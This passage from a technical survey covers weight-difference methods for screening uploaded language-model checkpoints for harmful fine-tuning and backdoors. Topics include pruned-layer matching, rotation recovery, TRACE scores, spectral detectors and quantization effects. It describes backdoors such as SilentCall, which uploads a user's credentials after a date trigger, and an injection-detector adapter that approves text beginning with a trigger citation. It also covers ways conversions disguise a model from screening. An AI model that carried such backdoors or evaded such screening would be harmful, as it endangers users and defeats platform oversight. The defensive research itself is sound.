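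Pruned models pose the opposite problem because they lack parts that the base has. Meta reported that it pruned Llama 3.2-3B and 1B from Llama 3.1-8B. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) identified which layers had survived. Each of the 3B model's 28 layers matches one of the 8B model's 32 layers, and the 8B layers without a match are 11, 17, 23 and 29. In the 1B model, 13 of 16 layers have a match. From the sixth layer on, the matches fall on every third layer of the 8B model, which suggests that the three unmatched layers came from layers 24, 27 and 30.

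Pruning can also make the layers narrower. Both Llama 3.2 models have 8,192 hidden units per MLP instead of 14,336, and Zhu and colleagues found that the surviving units in the 3B model's first layer are spread over the whole original range. Taking the first 8,192 rows of the base would therefore match most units with the wrong ones. The screener has to select the surviving rows and columns from the base and subtract only those. This is impossible with SliceGPT, which rotates the channels before deleting some, so each surviving channel is a mixture of the original ones.

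Some kinds of pruning preserve the pairing. Li and colleagues tested their family-tree method on magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero and leaves every matrix's name and shape unchanged. Subtraction is still valid, but the size score becomes less reliable. If the example matrix has normally distributed weights, zeroing the smaller half removes about 7 percent of its squared norm and gives ΔW a norm of 22.

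Developers can also turn an ordinary ("dense") model into a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several MLP blocks ("experts") and a small router chooses among them for each token. In the simplest version, every expert starts as a copy of the dense model's MLP, so the screener can subtract that MLP from each expert. Scoring the experts separately matters if an uploader has taken them from different fine-tunes, because pooling one harmful expert with seven clean ones would dilute its signal. The router has no counterpart in the base model. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) examined Qwen1.5-MoE, which inherited its embeddings and attention matrices from a dense model in their original order. Its experts are smaller than the dense MLP, so a screener would need to match them to it unit by unit.

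| Checkpoint | Structural change | What to compare with the base | What has no counterpart in the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 32 layers become 48 | Layers 1–24 with 1–24, layers 25–48 with 9–32 | Nothing |
| LLaMA Pro | 32 layers become 40 | The 32 original layers, and the new layers' readers with those of the copied layer | The new layers' writers, which started at zero |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | 32 layers become 16 | Layers 1–15 with 1–15, layer 16 with 32 | Nothing |
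| Llama 3.2-3B | 32 layers become 28, all narrower | All layers, after matching channels and units | Nothing |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | All 32 layers become narrower | All layers, after matching channels and units | Nothing |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | MLP blocks become experts | Attention directly, experts where their units match | The routers |

### Finding the right pairs again

As with quantization, the easiest fix is for the platform to apply the upload's documented conversion to its trusted base model before subtracting. This works only when the upload is adequately documented. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30 percent of the more than 1.5 million models then on Hugging Face named their parent model.

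Without documentation, the screener has to infer the pairing from the weights. For hidden units, this is an assignment problem. The screener computes the cosine between every unit's row in one model and every unit's row in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. In the two-unit network, both cosines are −0.08 when the reader's rows are paired by position and 1 when they are paired crosswise. Standard algorithms can solve this problem for thousands of units.

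Zhu and colleagues used this matching to build a statistical test of whether two models began training from independent random weights. In each layer, the test matches the rows of the two up matrices and measures the rank correlation between the matched order and the original order. In a fine-tune, each hidden unit should match the unit in the same position. For unrelated models, every order is equally likely, as long as the training of one of them treated all hidden units alike. The test can therefore compute an exact p-value for each layer, which is the probability of a correlation at least this strong between unrelated models, and combine the p-values of all layers.

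Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had the smallest p-value the computer could represent, about 10⁻³⁰⁸. One of these models, Llemma, was trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. A second test compared the plain distance between two models' weights with the distances to 99 shuffled copies of one model. It also identified every related pair, although 99 copies cannot give a p-value below 0.01. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights and compared them at four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

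The matching test failed to link Llama 2-7B to a rewritten copy of itself (p = 0.52). To make the copy, Zhu and colleagues rotated the model's channels, changed its normalization gains and rescaled its MLP matrices, compensating elsewhere to keep the outputs identical. They designed this rewrite to disguise a model, but quantizers that fold gains and rotate channels use the same algebra.

Their remedy is to match the gate and up results separately and check whether the two matchings agree. Any reordering of the hidden units must move both in the same way, so the matchings still agree after a shuffle, and in their experiments they also agreed after the rotation. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the result behaved like an ordinary p-value, while all 69 related pairs had values at or below 10⁻³⁰⁸. The matching uses activations, so the platform has to run both models on some text, but it doesn't need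 to know a backdoor's trigger.

This robust test can also compare individual layers. Zhu and colleagues used it this way to match layers of pruned Llama models to layers of their parents. For the 3B model, they tested all 32 × 28 pairs and counted a pair as a match if the test value was below 0.0001. If these values behave as p-values, chance would produce about 0.09 false matches on average among the 896 pairs. The same procedure found a parent layer for all 32 layers of Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B and for 23 of the 24 layers of the 1.3B version.

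Sometimes only part of a layer is shared. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid that takes some of its layers from Mistral 7B. The weights-only test, run on individual matrices in the hybrid's first block, gave p-values of 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the query matrix and 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrix, but 0.52 for the gate and 0.72 for the up matrix. A screener could subtract the query and value matrices but should leave out the gate and up matrices.

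A very small p-value is not enough to justify subtraction. Zhu and colleagues replaced each MLP of a Llama 2 fine-tune with one twice as wide and trained it, starting from random weights, to imitate the original. The robust test still found the relationship in every layer, with p-values between 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻⁶¹⁴. The test also can't distinguish a fine-tune of the base from a sibling descended from the same ancestor as the base.

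### Undoing a rotation

Rotations call for a different method, since no pairing of single channels exists. Zhang and Goldstein use the embedding tables, whose rows are easy to match by token. Every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so one rotation has to apply to the whole model. If E and E′ contain the rows of the tokens that both vocabularies share, the method finds the orthogonal matrix U that makes EUᵀ as close as possible to E′. If U is close to a permutation, the method replaces it with the exact permutation P. The p-value is at most

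d! · exp(−t²/2),

where d is the number of channels and t is the sum of the diagonal entries of PUᵀ. The factor d! allows for all the permutations the search could have chosen. With 4,096 channels, the formula drops below 1 once t exceeds about 245, and a table that someone has merely shuffled reaches 4,096.

The method works after long training because rotating the whole model doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Zhang and Goldstein point out this argument is only approximate for the common AdamW optimizer, but report good results even after trillions of additional training tokens. On LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognizing related models, their method classified every pair correctly. They also say the attention heads in all of the benchmark's models were in their original arrangement, which suggests that such rearrangements are rare among ordinary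 releases.

An estimated rotation is less useful for screening than for establishing ancestry. A permutation matches each unit either rightly or wrongly, and a correct one leaves no error, but a rotation estimate that is off by 1 percent of the matrix's norm leaves a spurious ΔW of norm 0.82, close to the size of an abliteration edit. Giving the alignment too much freedom can hide real differences. Zhu and colleagues tried to undo rotations by finding the matrix A that brings AX closest to Y, where X and Y are corresponding weight matrices, and found that this also aligned independently trained models. If A may be any matrix and X is square and invertible, A = YX⁻¹ makes the difference exactly zero for every upload, harmful or not.

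### Statistics that need no pairing

Shuffling or rotating a matrix's rows and columns leaves its singular values unchanged, although it changes those of ΔW. In the two-unit network, the writer matrix has singular values 1.22 and 0.59 both before and after the swap. After the earlier abliteration along (0.6, 0.8), they are 0.70 and 0. The matrix's singular values therefore distinguish the swap from the abliteration, which the norm and E1 of ΔW could barely do.

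The zero should also appear in large models, because abliteration leaves a matrix that writes to the residual stream unable to output anything along one direction. A random 4,096-by-14,336 down matrix with weights of typical size 0.02 has no singular value below about 1.1, so an exact zero would be easy to spot even if someone had shuffled the hidden units or rotated the residual stream. Real matrices are not random, so a platform would first have to check the smallest singular value of its own base model. Partial abliteration, which removes only some of the component along the direction, would leave the smallest singular value above zero.

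Most fine-tunes leave no such mark. A rank-one edit of norm 1 in an unrelated direction changes a typical singular value of the example matrix by only about 1/4096. A platform that checked only singular values would therefore miss nearly all harmful training.

Researchers mainly use these statistics to trace ancestry. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues and tests it on Llama 2-7B pruned with SliceGPT. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) adds the angles between the main directions of two matrices. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares its fingerprints with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure between 0 and 1, and its tests include pruned and quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that CKA stays the same when someone reorders, rotates or uniformly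 rescales the features of either model. This tolerance makes CKA less precise, and *FNF* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.91 between unrelated models. All these measures can help a platform find the right base, but they can't replace the screening score because none of them produces a ΔW.

### When a checkpoint cannot be scored

Dividing the norm of ΔW by the norm of the base matrix reveals many bad pairings. The ratio is about 0.016 for the example abliteration, but about 1.41 for two unrelated matrices of equal size. Which matrices have high ratios also helps identify the cause. Ratios near 1.4 in only the query and key matrices suggest that the two checkpoints use different rotary layouts. High ratios only in the MLP suggest shuffled hidden units, and high ratios everywhere suggest a rotation or the wrong base.

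If the platform scores a wrongly paired checkpoint, the size score produces a false positive and E1 usually produces a false negative. The alignment score depends on which way the spurious ΔW happens to point. If the two references are orthogonal and ΔW is equally likely to point towards or away from each, a quarter of such checkpoints would score 1, a quarter would score 0, and a quarter would score somewhere in between. For the remaining quarter, both amounts would be zero and the score would be undefined. Much smaller matching errors also matter, since exchanging two units in one writer is enough to make a checkpoint look abliterated.

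The platform should therefore return "cannot be scored" for any matrix whose ratio stays near 1.4 after it has tried the known conversions and matched the units. It should do the same if the gate and up matrices give different pairings, or if the only alignment is a rotation whose error is as large as the edits it is looking for. The platform can measure that error by applying the same rotation and estimation to its own clean base.

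When a checkpoint's structure has changed, the platform should give a separate verdict for each part. In LLaMA Pro, 32 of the 40 layers are original and would pass with a ΔW of zero, but all the new training is in the other eight. A platform that cannot score those eight should report that instead of passing the checkpoint. It could then run the upload on test prompts or compare its activations with the base's. Automatically passing unscored checkpoints would let through any harmful model that someone had converted, while flagging them all would fill the review queue with harmless GGUF files.

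## Controlled tests of screening scores when the training recipe changes

A researcher who trains every checkpoint in a test knows which ones are harmful and can count a score's mistakes exactly. Five projects have done this, with models of 360 million to 32 billion weights, and several report separating harmful from harmless checkpoints perfectly or nearly perfectly. Those results mostly come from one training recipe, a single combination of learning rate, number of steps, LoRA rank and type of data. Uploaders choose their own recipes, so the smaller experiments that varied the recipe are more useful to a platform.

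### Ranking and thresholds

Most of these tests report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.5, harmful checkpoints tend to score lower than harmless ones. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a platform can't use it alone to choose a threshold.

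Suppose harmless checkpoints score 1 and harmful ones score 2 under one recipe, but 3 and 4 under another. The AUROC is 1 for each recipe. A threshold of 1.5, which separates the first recipe's checkpoints perfectly, flags every harmless checkpoint from the second. Pooling the two recipes lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the harmful checkpoints that score 2 rank below the harmless ones that score 3.

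*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested a screening score on adapters of three LoRA ranks. The adapters were trained for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to detect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions in a user's text, but some also learned a backdoor that makes them approve any text beginning with a certain citation of an internet standard. The score is the standard deviation of the size-adjusted Frobenius norms of all the adapter's matrices, so it is high when training changed some matrices much more than others. Its AUROC was 1.000 within each rank, on 34 adapters of rank 16, six of rank 8 and six of rank 32. But the threshold from rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every harmless adapter of rank 32.

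Every harmless rank-32 adapter must therefore have scored higher than every poisoned rank-8 adapter, so no single threshold could have worked for both. The rank-8 backdoors were also weaker and worked only about half the time. The study recommends a separate threshold for each rank, which is practical because an adapter's configuration file lists its rank. If the uploader has merged the adapter into the full weights, the platform has to estimate the rank from the singular values of ΔW. The configuration file doesn't record the learning rate or the number of training steps, so the platform can't use it to set separate thresholds for those.

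### How TRACE places a checkpoint between references

Bao and colleagues call their alignment score TRACE, and they tested it on more recipes than anyone else. It treats all the entries of ΔW in the audited matrices as one long list of numbers, x. Write μ_C, μ_S and μ_B for the average updates, or prototypes, of the reference fine-tunes that learned to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, and to do ordinary tasks. The combined non-harmful prototype is

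μ_N = (μ_S + μ_B) / 2.

TRACE then finds the amounts γ_C and γ_N, neither of them negative, that make

‖x − γ_C μ_C − γ_N μ_N‖²

as small as possible. The score is

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that makes the score 0 when both amounts are zero. If neither amount comes out negative, they solve two equations:

γ_C ‖μ_C‖² + γ_N ⟨μ_C, μ_N⟩ = ⟨x, μ_C⟩

γ_C ⟨μ_C, μ_N⟩ + γ_N ‖μ_N‖² = ⟨x, μ_N⟩.

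The score s_H depends on the checkpoint only through the inner products of ΔW with the two prototypes, so any part of ΔW orthogonal to both has no effect. The length of ΔW has no effect either, so a different recipe changes s_H only if it turns ΔW towards one of the prototypes.

The main experiment used four models of 7 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. For each model, Bao and colleagues mixed harmful and ordinary examples in 19 proportions, from 0 to 100 percent harmful, and trained ten LoRA adapters at each proportion. This gave 760 checkpoints, each trained on 100 examples for 100 steps. The score followed the harmful proportion closely in all four models.

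Training data with a higher proportion of harmful examples also contains more harmful prompts, so the score could have been detecting only unpleasant text. To rule this out, the researchers trained pairs of checkpoints with the same prompts, order, seed and settings, and changed only the answers, so that one checkpoint in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.988. This control matters to platforms because the data for a harmless safety fine-tune may contain thousands of harmful prompts.

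The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for TRACE and two simpler scores.

| Score | Same data sources as the references | Comply against refuse | Different harmful dataset | Newly written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Frobenius norm of ΔW | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Five spectral statistics | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.632 | 0.664 |

An adaptation of Zhong and Raghunathan's method, under the name WeightWatch-SVD, scored between 0.566 and 0.661.

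TRACE does better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, most likely because the two tests with unfamiliar data included no harmful checkpoint with less than 5 percent harmful training examples. In a separate sweep against purely harmless checkpoints, the AUROC rose from 0.718 when 1 percent of examples were harmful to 0.843 at 2 percent and 0.995 at 5 percent.

The norm is a poor score when little of the training data is harmful (0.500 at 1 percent) but a good one when all of it is (0.963). Under this fixed recipe, harmful training evidently moved the weights further than ordinary training did. A platform could not rely on that difference when uploaders choose their own learning rates.

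### Recipe changes tested with TRACE

Bao and colleagues varied four settings, one at a time, while keeping the references fixed.

| Setting | Reference recipe | Other values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 and 0.0005 |
| Training steps | 100 | 50 and 200 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 4 and 16 |
| LoRA scaling factor α | 16 | 8 and 32 |

Testing changes to the training recipe took another 756 training runs. Each recipe's curve of median score against harmful proportion had a correlation of 0.993 to 1.000 with the reference recipe's curve. The gap between the lowest and highest medians stayed above 70 percent of its original size.

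This is good evidence that TRACE can rank checkpoints within any one of these recipes, but much weaker evidence that a common threshold would work across them. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave the correlation at exactly 1, and Bao and colleagues report that the recipe can shift the scale of the score. They give no false-positive rates for a fixed threshold, but some could be calculated from their existing runs. The eight altered recipes include 96 checkpoints trained without harmful data, and the false-positive rate is the share of these that exceed a threshold set on the reference recipe.

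In a further 300 checkpoints, saved after 10 to 200 training steps, ΔW kept growing under every kind of training, but the score stayed flat or fell in six of the eight combinations of model and non-harmful data. It rose modestly when Mistral trained on refusals and when Qwen trained on ordinary data, so longer harmless training in those two cases moves the score towards a false positive.

Another test switched between LoRA and full fine-tuning. References trained with one method still ordered checkpoints trained with the other, with rank correlations between 0.916 and 0.991. This is surprising because, in three of the four models, the two methods' directions from non-harmful to harmful training were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.003 to 0.006. A small but consistent component along the references is apparently enough to preserve the order, but it may not be enough to keep the score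 stable when rounding error or another training stage also has a small component along the references.

The most realistic test used 10,000 examples per checkpoint, a hundred times more than before, from 13 instruction-tuning sources, with 0 to 10 percent harmful data. The original references still gave rank correlations of 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen. The LoRA settings and learning rate were the same as in the reference recipe, so this experiment tested changes in the size and variety of the data but not in the training method.

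The paper's appendices do not test merging, quantization or several training stages in a row. Bao and colleagues list multi-stage training and reinforcement learning as future work. There is therefore no direct experimental support yet for the earlier predictions that TRACE should resist rounding noise and DARE, but fail when a later stage mildly opposes the harmful one.

The score also depends on which kinds of harm the reference set includes. On backdoored checkpoints, the original references gave an AUROC of 0.232, so clean checkpoints usually scored as more harmful than backdoored ones. When a quarter or half of the training examples were poisoned, the average AUROC was 0.000. Adding a prototype from 24 backdoored reference models raised the overall AUROC to 0.721, but it ranged from 0.563 for OLMo to 0.990 for Qwen. Adding the prototype also lowered the AUROC on the original task from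 0.911 to 0.875.

### Spectral statistics on 500 LoRA adapters

A detector that learns from labelled examples of backdoors doesn't need to compare update directions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe each adapter by five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Three of them are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm and the concentration ratio without squares. The fourth is the entropy

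H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the singular values divided by their sum. H is 0 when the update has a single direction and log r when r directions are equally strong. The fifth, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest. Logistic regression, a standard method of classification, combines the resulting 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor.

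Each of three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights had its own detector, calibrated on 500 adapters. Of these, 400 were harmless and came from eight datasets, and 100 had backdoors with one of two triggers. The detectors made no mistakes on 100 further adapters per model, half of them backdoored.

These further adapters used the same two triggers and four of the same harmless datasets as the calibration adapters, but different random seeds. The main test also kept the LoRA rank at 16. It therefore shows that the detector recognizes new runs of the recipes used in calibration. Even for those recipes, zero false positives among 50 harmless adapters is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

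On average over the four matrices, the best single statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, while the two measures of size were the weakest for all three. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues ignored direction when scoring each statistic, because a value that is high for backdoors in one model may be low for them in another. A platform would therefore have to repeat the calibration for every base model, which would take 500 training runs per model.

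The spectral row in the TRACE table comes from a detector that Bao and colleagues trained on labelled adapters for each model, using the same five types of statistics. It achieved an AUROC of only 0.640 on familiar data. This version used only query and value matrices, and it was trained to detect general compliance with harmful requests instead of a trigger. Either difference could explain the gap. The statistics are based on the assumption that weight changes concentrate in a few directions, and there is no obvious reason why broad harmful training would have that effect.

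### Token salience and a lower learning rate

Khilar needs only a few clean fine-tunes of the suspect model's base, and no examples of backdoors. The method assumes that learning to react to a trigger changes a model's early matrices in a way that affects the trigger's tokens more than others. It subtracts a clean fine-tune, rather than the base, from the suspect. For a given matrix, D is this difference, and x(k) is the input that token k produces at that matrix in the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The token's salience is the length of D·x(k), averaged over the query, key and value matrices of a layer or over the gate and up matrices of its MLP.

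Raw salience is almost useless because every fine-tune of a base tends to amplify the same tokens. Across the vocabulary, the values for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the salience σ(k) for every pair of clean fine-tunes, takes the mean m(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, and converts the suspect's value to

z(k) = (σ(k) − m(k)) / s(k).

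Five clean fine-tunes give ten pairs, and the fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the suspect model's task. Khilar decides whether a model has a backdoor by comparing its highest z over all tokens and scanned layers with the highest z from clean models not used in calibration.

The test models learned to answer questions about capital cities. The backdoored ones agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token came from the trigger phrase. In a separate comparison of three trigger designs, the standardized score found every trigger and raw salience found none.

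The false positives appeared when the learning rate changed. Two clean models that had trained at a quarter of the usual rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Their updates were smaller than usual, so a size score would have erred in the opposite direction. The subtraction offers a simple explanation. Suppose every fine-tune with the usual recipe contains a common part G and a part of its own. When two such fine-tunes are subtracted, G cancels. At a quarter of the learning rate, the suspect contains roughly G/4, and the difference includes

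G/4 − G = −(3/4) G.

The calibration pairs contain nothing like this, so tokens that G affects strongly get unusually high scores.

The rescaling to the median clean norm corrects this. Khilar applies it to each model's difference from the base before subtracting one difference from the other. In the example, this multiplies G/4 by about 4, so G cancels again. This explains why both false positives among the six clean models disappeared. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate dropped from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

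Rescaling corrects an update's length but not its direction. Suppose a harmless fine-tune of norm 1 is followed by training of norm 3 in an orthogonal direction that contains none of G. The total norm is 3.16, and scaling the update back to norm 1 leaves only 0.32 G. After subtraction, the difference contains −0.68 G, almost as much as the quarter-rate models had before the correction. Harmless checkpoints with several training stages could therefore still cause false alarms, although nobody has tested this.

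The evidence is also small. There were no false positives among six models, but the true false-positive rate could still be up to 39 percent. The largest model in the main tests had half a billion weights, every run used the same synthetic task, and one training example in eight carried the trigger. All the fine-tunes kept their embedding tables frozen, unlike those of most uploaders. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold came from a single clean model, and at a given layer the highest scores of two clean models could differ by a factor of two or three.

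### A harmless twin for each suspect

Pallakonda and colleagues avoid the problem by training a harmless twin with the same recipe as the suspect model. They tested it on SilentCall, a backdoor in models that run commands on a user's computer. When the system date is in 2026, the backdoored model carries out the user's request and also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The twin was trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half.

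The tests measured each model's drift from the base with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30 percent of a base matrix's weights lie below some value and 31 percent of the fine-tuned matrix's weights do, the gap at that value is 0.01. Each model's score is the largest KS statistic among its matrices.

| Base model | Harmless twin | Backdoored model | Ratio |
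|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The harmless 8B model drifted about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model. Any fixed drift limit high enough to accept the harmless model would also accept the backdoored one, so only the comparison with a twin is informative.

The backdoored models had twice as many training examples and therefore took more steps, but Pallakonda and colleagues report that the gap remained between checkpoints with equal numbers of steps. This makes training length an unlikely explanation, though the poisoned data could differ from the harmless data in other ways that affect drift. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained only one harmless twin per model size, so the results don't show how often a ratio of 1.46 would arise between two harmless models trained from different seeds.

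Training one twin takes little compute, since the fine-tuning runs by Pallakonda and colleagues took at most about half an hour on four data-centre GPUs. Knowing the recipe is harder, because a model card can be wrong or incomplete. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how much mismatch in the recipe the comparison tolerates. Khilar's result is a reason for caution, because a fourfold change in one setting was enough to push two clean models over the threshold.

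### Larger models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that the score that separated all adapters for the 1.5B model had an AUROC of only 0.65 on the 7B version, and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. The paper attributes the drop to random seeds. At 7B, the adapter's starting values affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did.

The comparison has weaknesses. The 7B test had only four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, so a single clean adapter scoring above all the poisoned ones would have limited the AUROC to 0.75. Most of the poisoned 7B adapters were also trained on 3 to 15 poisoned examples, while the repeated runs at 1.5B used 15 to 24, so lighter poisoning may explain part of the drop.

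The same score also failed on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. Its AUROC on six adapters was 0.56, while the average norm reached 1.000. If three of the six adapters were clean, random scores would rank all the poisoned ones highest one time in 20, so a good result from the best of several statistics, chosen afterwards, is weak evidence. But the original score's failure suggests that it was tuned to one base model, whether or not model size also matters.

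Other evidence also suggests that backdoors are harder to find in larger models. Khilar quotes the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, which concludes that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones. The SilentCall ratio fell from 2.20 on the 4B model to 1.46 on the 8B model, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Khilar never ran the standardized salience score on models larger than 0.5B. On a 1.5B model, an earlier version without standardization ranked a word of the trigger phrase between 370th and 666th.

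Bao and colleagues found no such decline for harmful compliance. With new references for each size, TRACE's rank correlation was 0.987 for Qwen3-8B, 0.994 for Qwen3-14B and 0.960 for Qwen3-32B. At both larger sizes, it perfectly separated checkpoints with 5 percent harmful data from harmless ones. Size may matter more for backdoors because a backdoor changes the model's answers only after a rare phrase, while general compliance changes them for a whole class of requests. A platform should therefore not take TRACE's results on large models as evidence about hidden triggers.

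### Why a false-positive rate belongs to one recipe

A checkpoint's score can be thought of as a sum:

score = effect of the recipe + variation between runs + effect of harmful training.

When every checkpoint in a test uses the same recipe, the first term is the same for all of them, so it does not affect the AUROC. A threshold chosen from the data includes this term's value, and the threshold keeps that value even when it is applied to an upload with a different recipe.

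A change in training recipe can greatly increase false positives. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve, and the platform sets its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so that 1 percent of harmless checkpoints exceed it. If another recipe raises all scores by one standard deviation, 9 percent of its harmless checkpoints exceed the threshold, and if it raises them by two, 37 percent do. A recipe that lowers all scores causes missed detections instead.

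Training more harmless checkpoints with the original recipe gives a more precise estimate of the variation between runs but no information about how scores vary between recipes. For that purpose, 400 adapters trained with one recipe count as a single observation. A platform with a budget for 40 harmless fine-tunes would learn more from ten recipes with four seeds each, varying settings such as rank, learning rate and training length, than from 40 seeds of one recipe.

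The platform could then leave out one recipe at a time, set the threshold with the other nine, and count the false positives among the omitted recipe's four checkpoints. If these counts vary widely, the platform needs to correct the score for rank or norm before applying a threshold. It should also repeat the test after the correction, since Khilar's rescaling corrects only for differences in length.

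## Controlled tests that round or quantize a known fine-tune

Uploaders often change a model's precision after training it, but none of TRACE's recipe tests included this step. In other experiments, researchers take a fine-tune with a known ΔW, store it in fewer bits, and check what remains of ΔW. The results confirm much of the arithmetic on rounding and show that two quantized files can carry almost the same trace of training yet behave very differently.

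### A panda preference at 4 bits

*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from data that never mention it. The researchers told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a clean list of numbers, sampled 7,500 examples, and trained two "panda students" on them with rank-8 LoRA adapters and different seeds. They trained two controls on sequences from a copy without the instruction. They also trained two students on text that openly mentions pandas, stopping early, when their preference was about as strong as the panda students'. They merged every adapter into the full weights before quantizing, as many uploaders do.

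At 4 bits, the researchers compared NF4 with HQQ (half-quadratic quantization), which needs no sample text, according to Hugging Face's *HQQ*. Both methods quantized the same 196 matrices in groups of 64 weights and left the output layer in 16 bits. The norms of their rounding errors differed by only about 4 percent. The researchers then asked each model in 50 ways for its favourite animal and averaged the probability that the answer began with "panda".

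| Storage | Controls | Panda students, two seeds | Openly trained students, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| HQQ, 8-bit | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
| NF4, 4-bit | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

The hidden preference, measured as the excess over the controls, rose to 1.23 and 1.30 times its original strength under 4-bit HQQ and fell to 0.27 and 0.30 times under NF4. Little changed at 8 bits, which fits the earlier estimate that rounding becomes a problem between 8 and 4 bits. At 3 bits even the base model's answers deteriorated, and at 2 bits no model gave valid one-word answers.

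### What 99 percent survival leaves out

Write d for a student's ΔW at 16 bits and d_Q for the difference after quantizing both the student and the base. The study measures how much of the fine-tune survives as

⟨d_Q, d⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩,

and reports 0.998 for HQQ and 0.994 for NF4. Both values are close to 1, as the arithmetic predicted.

However, the ratio is a projection, so it measures only the part of d_Q that lies along d. If d were (1, 0) and d_Q were (1, 10), the ratio would be 1, even though d_Q would be about ten times as long as d and nearly perpendicular to it.

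Another of the study's measurements gives the size of the part that the ratio ignores. The quantized difference is d + R − R₀, where R and R₀ are the rounding errors of the student and the base. If both errors have norm e and the cosine between them is c, then

‖R − R₀‖ = e √(2(1 − c)).

The study reports cosines of 0.88 for HQQ and 0.96 for NF4. Quantizing the base as well as the upload therefore leaves about 49 percent of the norm of the error e for HQQ and 28 percent for NF4.

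Whether the remainder is large depends on e, for which the study gives no value. A rough estimate is possible, because the 196 matrices hold about 6.5 billion weights and 4-bit rounding typically changes a weight of ordinary size by about 0.002:

e ≈ 0.002 × √6,500,000,000 ≈ 160.

On this estimate, the remainder has a norm of about 79 for HQQ and 45 for NF4, which is 14 and 8 times the norm of the fine-tune d (about 5.7). If the typical error were half as big, the ratios would still be about 7 and 4. At the original estimate, the cosine between d_Q and d would be about 0.07 for HQQ and 0.12 for NF4, so over 99 percent of the fine-tune could survive in a ΔW that is almost entirely rounding noise.

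A size score would then mostly measure the quantizer. The alignment score should do much better, since it depends on inner products with its references and the projection onto d hardly changed. A search for single strong directions might also succeed. If the fine-tune's squared norm is spread evenly over the 196 matrices, its norm in each is about 0.41, and because the adapter has rank 8, its strongest direction has a singular value of at least 0.14. In a matrix with m rows, n columns and independent errors of typical size σ, a direction can be distinguished from the noise if its singular value exceeds σ(mn)^(1/4). For the largest matrices of this model, that threshold is about 0.09 after subtracting a base quantized with HQQ, but 0.18 after subtracting a full-precision base. Quantizing the base could therefore determine whether the search detects the fine-tune. This remains a prediction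 because the study calculated no singular values of d_Q.

We can also use the error cosines to test the arithmetic on a common grid. A fine-tune of norm 5.7 changes a typical weight by about 0.00007, or 1 percent of a 4-bit step. For changes that small, the formula for two-sided rounding predicts a remainder of about 31 percent of e and a cosine of about 0.95. NF4's cosine of 0.96 is close to this, but HQQ's 0.88 is too low, so its grid must have moved between the base and the student. This is probably because HQQ fits an offset to each group of 64 weights, so a small change to a few of them can shift the rounding of the whole group.

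### The same trace with opposite behaviour

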